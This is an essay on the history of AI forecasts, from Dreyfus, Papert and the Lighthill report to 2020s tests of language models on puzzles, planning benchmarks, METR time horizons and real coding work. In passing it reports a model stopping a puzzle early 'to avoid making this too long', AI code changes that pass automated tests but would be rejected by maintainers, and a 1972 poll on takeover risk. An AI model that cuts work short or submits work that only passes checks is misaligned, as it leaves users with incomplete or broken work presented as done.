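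Dreyfus made a similar argument about problem solving. Newell and Simon had compared the General Problem Solver's steps with those of a person working on the same logic problem. The person once went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Newell and Simon suggested giving the program a little hindsight. Dreyfus objected that it would then have to recheck every past step, unless it could already tell which ones mattered. He thought people could pick out what was essential, use things at the edge of their attention, and tolerate ambiguity, and that no digital computer could do any of these.

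From this he concluded that two of the four types of intelligent activity he identified were beyond digital computers, a much stronger claim than that progress had stagnated. He said significant progress on those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay close to what programs could already do. Papert saw that the third claim depended on the claim of stagnation, so he attacked the claim of stagnation.

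Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had never said how to measure progress or how much of it would prove him wrong. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of very early work published in 1963. Someone who read only that anthology would see early successes followed by nothing, even if there had been progress since. Papert's best example was the chess program that beat Dreyfus in 1967, in a game Papert had arranged himself.

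Other examples concerned things an outsider could easily misread. In a later article, Dreyfus complained that MIT's robot arm took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change. He added that the time had fallen tenfold while the article was in press, though he thought even that unimportant. He also wrote that customers could now buy several dozen kinds of machines that read print. The obstacle, he said, had been making them cheaper than typists, and the moon project had 10,000 times the research budget.

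Papert also found a serious mistake in arithmetic. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. With Papert's figure of about seven legal moves at each turn, there are about 80 million billion sequences, and a computer that checked a million a second would need roughly 2,500 years. The error mattered because Dreyfus relied partly on this claim to class checkers as programmable and chess as not.

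Papert also argued more generally that a maturing science looks stagnant from outside. The first aviation engineers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later ones specialised in metals or mathematics and couldn't have built a plane alone. This is true of many sciences, but people could say it of any field that slows down. A better test is whether the specialised work leads to more capable general systems. By 1968 it had produced better programs for chess and calculus, but there was little sign of a general one.

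He also thought it "almost perverse" to draw large conclusions from the failures of very small experiments, each of which took less effort than writing a new programming language. Computers a thousand or a million times larger might do better. That was a fair objection to Dreyfus's theory of permanent limits, but it applied equally to the optimists' forecasts, which relied on the successes of the same small experiments.

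Dreyfus's three claims fared differently. He was right about stagnation in translation and general problem solving, but wrong about chess. Most of the programs he criticised were close to the limits of their methods. But digital computers later did many of the things he thought they could not. Muehlhauser defends him by reading "digital computer" as shorthand for a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. That reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote that progress required a different kind of machine.

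### The 1972 survey

Neither Dreyfus nor Papert could say what most researchers believed. In the first known poll on the question, in 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Donald Michie, founder of Britain's longest-established AI group, at Edinburgh, published the results. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) printed them as a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*.

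In Michie's 1972 survey, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). So nearly three-quarters did not expect them by 1992, about when the "generation" in Minsky's prediction would end. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer was further off than in many modern surveys. Someone who knew the field only through its most famous members would have thought it far more optimistic than it was.

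According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, Michie wrote very little about the poll's method, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Respondents apparently did not say how confident they were. They also answered five years after Minsky's forecast and fifteen after Simon's, so their answers cannot show what researchers thought at the time of either forecast. The poll was mainly useful to people making decisions in 1973.

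The respondents also split fairly evenly over whether a takeover by AI was a negligible or a substantial risk, and few called it overwhelming. In the same year ten researchers, including McCarthy and Michie, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. They predicted several risks but said it was too early to act on them. In a study of the meeting, Powell (2023) calls that argument disingenuous. If she is right, what researchers said about timing depended partly on the consequences of saying it.

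### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking or writing to researchers. He finished his report in July 1972, and in early 1973 the council published it with four replies in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

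Lighthill was not fully independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes how the Science Research Council worried about cost and strongly steered him on what the report should find. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, also documents the steer, but argues that Lighthill was applying a principle he held throughout his career as well, that the best research stays close to practical problems.

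That principle shaped how he divided the field. Category A was advanced automation, machines that do useful work such as reading characters or identifying molecules. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots". It covered programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining the brain, such as those that played chess or worked with toy blocks. Since he defined B as a bridge, he judged it mainly by what it contributed to the other two.

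Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and very little in B. He named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointment. He also observed that programs succeeded only when their designers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one subject, with DENDRAL as his best example. The record of the previous fifteen years supports his point about knowledge better than his point about combinatorial explosion.

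Lighthill also compared AI with conventional engineering. A British company had used conventional control theory to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and regulators had certified that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He wrote that AI's pattern-recognition programs were not yet competitive with conventional methods.

In 1972, respected scientists who still shared the early optimism wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill answered that anyone judging such predictions should look at how the earlier ones had turned out. He thought general-purpose programs were "as remote as ever".

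Lighthill added a separate postscript on Winograd's SHRDLU because it had revived some researchers' hopes. He admired Winograd's thesis and thought its main value was for the psychology of language. He noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks on a table. He expected that extending the method to a much wider subject would lead to combinatorial explosion. He was right that the method would not extend far, though missing knowledge was a bigger obstacle than search.

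### Replies to Lighthill

Lighthill had listed about fifty people whose work or comments had helped him, including McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson. Michie's most damaging point was that Lighthill had only read the leading Americans' papers and had never asked their opinion, although the American effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Michie also objected to calling robots a bridge. He wrote that aerodynamics connects the study of aeroplanes with the study of birds, and nobody would call it "building wind tunnels" after its equipment.

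Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He said researchers had known about combinatorial explosion for years and had developed heuristics in response. Nobody could yet tell how much heuristics would achieve, so he considered Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge almost an act of faith. But Sutherland admitted that no one knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. He also thought much British work was about seven years behind the best American laboratories.

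Sutherland said the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He had a good case where a council was deciding which projects to fund, but the failures were some of the best evidence available to anyone judging the next forecast.

Some replies to Lighthill were hostile, but Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with him. Needham thought that several ideas AI researchers claimed as their own had come from elsewhere. He doubted that researchers would find many more general principles for using heuristics, but he cited one they had already proved, the theorem behind the A* search method.

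McCarthy wrote in his review that AI had recognised combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and Minsky's 1961 survey supports this. McCarthy also thought the landing system was a poor comparison, because it relied on radio signals and a clear runway. He thought a plane would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

McCarthy then conceded much of Lighthill's criticism of the forecasts. He wrote that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. The inventors of the General Problem Solver, and later of PLANNER, the programming language behind SHRDLU, had mistakenly believed that any kind of problem would fit their scheme, which led to published predictions with dates. McCarthy wished that inventors of such schemes would express their hopes more cautiously. So although Lighthill was wrong about what researchers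 knew, he was right that some of them had made forecasts as if the problem were nearly solved.

McCarthy still believed in the goal. A memo from his files, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), states that machines will eventually be able to do any intellectual task that people can. It also warns that government support for AI will end in disappointment if it ignores the state of the science. By 1973, McCarthy, a leading optimist, and the field's best-known critic agreed that the early predicted dates had been wrong.

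### How Lighthill's own forecasts turned out

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and declined to speculate about anything after 2000. His expectations should be checked in the same way as those of the people he criticised.

| Subject | Lighthill's view in 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that learn and handle a large store of knowledge | Unrealistic in the 20th century | Correct |
| Recognising handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Wrong: machines read handwritten cheques and addresses by the late 1990s |
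| Learning to recognise speech from many speakers | Feasible only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits | Wrong: dictation programs with large vocabularies were on sale by the late 1990s |
| Translation programs versatile enough to sell | Poor prospects | Wrong in the long run |
| Computer teaching in ordinary language | Too early to start in the 1970s | Correct for that decade |
| AI as a single field | Would gradually split between automation and brain research | Mostly wrong: the parts specialised, but the field survived |

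Lighthill was most accurate on the broadest question, which also mattered most for the forecasts of human-level AI. His mistakes were about particular tasks, where he assumed that the difficulties of existing programs would last. Speech and handwriting recognition improved greatly once programs could learn from large collections of examples on faster computers. He had considered this kind of learning for speech and rejected it, again because of combinatorial explosion.

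"Completely out of reach" also lacked a date, as did Minsky's bet about reading print, so a funder could not have used either statement to decide what to expect in ten years.

### Would a neutral reader have believed the critics?

In 2016 Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have concluded at the time. If he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and spent most of that time with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have believed them. If he had studied it for more than 40 hours, with the job of estimating progress for a large funder, his views would probably have been closer to Shannon's and Pierce's. He thinks this is more likely for the years after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus.

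Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But he admits that he knows what happened over the next fifty years, so he can't read them as someone in 1965 would have. Back then, he might have given up on Dreyfus's paper because of its loose language, or assumed that the experts had seen a flaw he had missed. Long-term forecasting also had more prestige in the 1960s, because the best-known studies of how badly experts forecast came later.

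Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, are less sure that Dreyfus should have persuaded anyone, because he was an outsider with no relevant expertise who flatly contradicted the specialists, and such people are usually wrong. They see a few signs of quality in his argument, including his apparent knowledge of current work. Papert would have disputed that he had such knowledge, and anyone could have checked by comparing Dreyfus's references with recent theses. A careful reader should have trusted Dreyfus on the programs of the 1950s, but much less on those of 1965.

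Armstrong and colleagues conclude that researchers should at least have accepted that Dreyfus might be partly right. They could then have watched to see whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued. This is sensible advice, and researchers could have followed it without settling any argument about the nature of thought.

Hindsight also affects which critics people still read. When Armstrong posted the study online, a reader objected that it included Dreyfus because he had turned out to be somewhat right. Another comment replied that the study also included the Dartmouth proposal, which had been very wrong. This reply answers the charge of favouring critics, but both cases became famous partly because of how they turned out. A person who doubts every new technology will sometimes be right, and later readers will tend to remember those occasions. Taube was as sceptical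 as Dreyfus and published four years earlier, but his arguments would not have helped a reader much.

Dreyfus had hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967, the tenth anniversary of Simon's speech, to compare its four predictions with the results, a test that required neither expertise nor hindsight. By then, none of the predictions had clearly come true. Two months later, Papert wrote that it would be easier to accuse Simon of underestimating the field's achievements and potential than of exaggerating them.

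## Tests of whether 2020s AI fails as problems grow

Dreyfus and Papert argued over whether AI had stagnated, but they did not agree on how to measure its progress. One way is to give a system a small version of a problem, then progressively larger versions, and record the size at which it starts to fail. Researchers have repeatedly tested 2020s AI this way, sometimes with the same puzzles that the symbolic programs were given.

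### How language models differ from symbolic programs

Most leading AI systems are now large language models, which don't run on hand-written rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens the approaches that led to correct answers. Since 2024, companies have used this stage to build reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer.

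Learning from data avoids much of the hand-coding that limited STUDENT and SHRDLU, and it can use faster computers. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as computation increased, by roughly a tenth for each tenfold increase. Developers can therefore estimate how well a bigger model will predict text before they pay to train it, but they still have to test it to find out which problems it can solve.

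### Enlarging old puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be controlled. The researchers distrusted published exams because the answers may be in the training data. They suspected this partly because models had done worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done better.

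Two of the puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi and rearranging toy blocks. Another was a variant of the missionaries and cannibals, in which actors and their agents must cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them. They must swap places by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.

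| Puzzle | What grows | Fewest moves | Size at which reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | *n* discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | *n* checkers of each colour | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Pairs of actors and agents | 11 for three pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Number of blocks | At most two per block | About 30 blocks for the model DeepSeek-R1 |

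The main comparison paired each reasoning model with an ordinary one built on the same base. The pairs were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal solution, however long. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but every model scored close to zero on large ones.

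Two other results made the failures look worse. As a puzzle approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model wrote less working, even though it was well below its output limit. When the prompt included a complete method for solving the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

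### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of the river crossings were impossible. No more than five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three people, but the Apple team had tested larger groups and marked the models as failing. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes, along with towers of more than 12 discs. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

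Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and an early version put the limit at six or seven discs because of a mistaken assumption that models write out all the earlier moves again at every step. The corrected limit can't explain failures at eight discs, which need only about 2,600 tokens.

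Lawsen accepted this and suggested that the models were stopping early to keep their answers short. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That probably happened in some cases, but stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first error typically came around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

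The Blocks World test had a different flaw. Its instructions called for the shortest plan, which is NP-hard to find, but the simulator accepted any plan that worked. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a much harder problem than the test required.

### What small errors do to long solutions

The Tower of Hanoi can be solved without search. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always going round in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The difficulty is doing this hundreds of times without a mistake.

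If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of *m* correct moves in a row is *p*ᵐ. The ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves, so a solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete that sequence without a mistake 0.999¹⁰²³ of the time, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs, 31 moves | 8 discs, 255 moves | 10 discs, 1,023 moves | 12 discs, 4,095 moves |
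|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

A small, steady error rate is therefore enough to make a solver look competent at five discs and hopeless at ten. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the solver complete a solution ten times as long with the same chance of success. But each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so this adds only three or four discs.

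The Apple results do not fit a steady error rate well, though. A solver that typically makes its first mistake around move 40 would finish the 31 moves for five discs about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs almost every time. It also got past 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. The models apparently made more mistakes per move on bigger puzzles, perhaps because they had more discs to keep track of.

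Some critics blamed the failures on randomness, since a language model usually picks each token partly by chance. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely token. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% when its choices were partly random.

Checking can greatly improve these odds. If a solver makes one error in 1,000 moves but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only one error per 10,000 moves remains, and its chance of solving the puzzle with ten discs rises from 36% to 90%. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal but unhelpful move can always be undone, but an illegal move invalidates the whole list. A person handling real discs sees at once that a large one is sitting on a small one, but the models in Apple's test had to write their final list without feedback from the simulator.

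Breaking a long puzzle into short requests did not stop one model from failing as the puzzle grew. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, the model began to fail at around eight. The short requests removed the output limit, but the model still had to get all 255 moves right for eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, beginning to struggle at four discs. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

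A model can avoid most of the problem by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. A computer can run a correct program with practically no errors, however many moves there are.

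Shojaee and colleagues object that the program is well known and probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce it without understanding the puzzle. That is a fair reason to forbid code in a study of how models reason, but it matters less for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, because the systems people use can write and run programs. Even with code, finding the shortest way to rearrange many blocks would still be hard because of combinatorial explosion.

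### Long plans and hard searches

The river-crossing puzzle can have a long solution without requiring a difficult search. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four people. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but the pattern is simple because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time.

The pattern does not work in a boat that holds three, because two pairs do not fit. The model had the most trouble with four and five pairs in this boat, and it wrote out the most reasoning for them. These solutions are far shorter than the one for 100 pairs, but few routes avoid a forbidden combination. The model had little trouble with the small crossings in a boat for two, so the failures that Shojaee and colleagues found at three pairs did not occur in all language models of the time.

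Planning researchers had reached a pessimistic conclusion about language models before Apple did. PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, included block puzzles with no more than five blocks, and models of that time could not reliably solve even these. When researchers replaced words such as "stack" with meaningless ones, some models solved none of the puzzles.

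In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on much larger problems. They took eight kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, including blocks, lifts, deliveries and planetary rovers, and generated 45 new problems of each kind. The largest block problem had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a separate program checked the plans. The researchers later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

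| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best symbolic planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The symbolic planners had half an hour per problem on an ordinary processor, while the language models used vastly more computing power. But the change from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 took only four months. Corrêa and colleagues attribute it mainly to training for problems that need reasoning, so a test of ordinary language models in early 2025 would have been a poor guide to how later models performed.

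Memory of familiar puzzles explains only part of the result. Judging by its written working, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem even when every name was a random string. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer of those problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

On the block problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 and the best symbolic planner solved 29. The model often put every block on the table first, a method that needs almost no search. It did worse on Sokoban, where it solved 15 problems and the best planner solved 22. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse but cannot pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck, so the solver has to look ahead. On the lift problems, the planners solved all 45 and the model solved 36. Those plans are easy to find but can be very long, so the model's failures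 there more likely came from slips than from trouble with search.

The test asked only for a plan that worked. When the plan must be the shortest possible, symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage.

### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

Puzzles have fixed rules and test a narrow range of skills. METR, a research non-profit, has tried to measure AI performance on practical tasks using a single scale. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The models have tools and can take many steps, so they can write code, run it and correct it when it fails.

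METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial run.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*. The formula is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* measures how much the odds worsen each time the task doubles in length.
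4. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives a one-half chance of success.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault.

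OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's is 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

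### Success more than half the time

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

This gap is wider than the error arithmetic predicts. If failures came only from slips at a steady rate, GPT-5 would complete 44-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR explains the difference by noting that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some fairly short tasks are beyond it, and trying again or checking more carefully may not help with those.

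METR does not publish horizons for 99% success, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives about half a minute, but that estimate is unreliable because it is so far from the data. Horizons at those two levels have grown at very similar rates, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, the tasks AI can do dependably are also getting longer, but from a much lower starting point.

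### Criticism of the time horizons

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the human times, so it had used an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it hardly affects models whose horizons are already measured in hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential.

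Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The available data could not rule out a more serious problem. If METR gave the longest tasks to its most skilled people, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time could be different.

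Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, raising the number that last at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That month Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

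The most important criticism is that nearly all the original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Such tasks are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning, so training may improve scores on them faster than it improves other work. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress had not sped up in the same way on another measure, which did not let models use external tools, though there was little earlier data to compare.

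METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. For its November update it added a few tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

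Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. The projections are not METR's own measurements, so the gap is better evidence against extending METR's curve to ordinary jobs than against the curve itself.

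Given these objections, a claim like "AI can do a week's work" is unreliable without a description of the work. But the objections do not account for the growth, because successive models attempted the same tasks under the same rules, and the later models completed much longer tasks.

### Whether the limit stays in place

Each model in these studies usually fails on problems above a certain size, as Shojaee and colleagues found. Their suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up less well, because within about a year newer models were handling block problems far larger than those DeepSeek-R1 had failed on.

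How fast the limit rises depends partly on the unit used to measure it. If a model's error rate halves, it can manage solutions twice as long, but in the Tower of Hanoi this adds only one disc, because each disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Progress that looks exponential in hours of work can therefore look slow and steady in discs. Similarly, each doubling in computer speed added a constant fraction of a half-move to the depth of chess search. Hours are the better unit for most practical work, because adding one more part to a job does not usually double its length.

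AI has improved less on problems that need real search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 planning problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, but on the 45 Sokoban problems the number rose only from 11 to 15. Combinatorial explosion still limits these systems, as it limits the symbolic planners, none of which solved more than 22 of the Sokoban problems.

The clearest difference from the 1960s is that improvements now carry over from one kind of problem to another. The early forecasters wrongly assumed this would happen with their own programs. In the planning test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all eight kinds of problem.

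It is less certain that the improvement extends to work without checkable answers. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations in November 2026, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but on a single task that staff scored by hand. For checkable work, a failure like that of the 1960s would first appear as a lengthening doubling time, and METR had found no such slowdown up to November 2026.

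## How 2020s AI performs on real work

On most of METR's tasks, a model succeeds if a program accepts its answer. In 1966 the ALPAC committee applied a harder test to machine translation by checking whether the output saved any time or money once people had corrected and read it. Since 2025 several groups have collected similar evidence about current AI by timing programmers working with and without it, and by showing its output to people who know what a client or an employer would accept.

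### Programmers with and without AI

METR ran the closest modern equivalent of ALPAC's post-editing experiment between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

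The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved 20%. People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up are therefore poor evidence.

ALPAC had found something similar: correcting machine translations slowed down the fastest translators and sped up the slowest. METR's programmers were more like the fast translators. They knew their projects well, so a machine's first draft helped them less than it would have helped a newcomer.

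In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and it published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026).

| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

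Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no change. METR also considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

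The missing tasks were mostly ones where people expected AI to help a lot, so METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the table shows. That is likely, but the programmers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI was saving them time. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably ended by early 2026, but nobody knows how large the gain was. Both trials predate the leading models of late 2026.

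### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, consists of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests determine whether the change works. In a real project, the maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they have to look after the code afterward.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had already passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so their standards were evidently somewhat subjective. METR adjusted for this by treating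 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After that adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and some broke another part of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

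Some of these faults take much more work to fix than others. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on style. A maintainer can tidy a working change much faster than repair a broken one, so the models had become more useful in a way that the acceptance rate did not measure.

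The study gave each model only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not treat the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than the test scores, but that difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only the models that were leading at their release.

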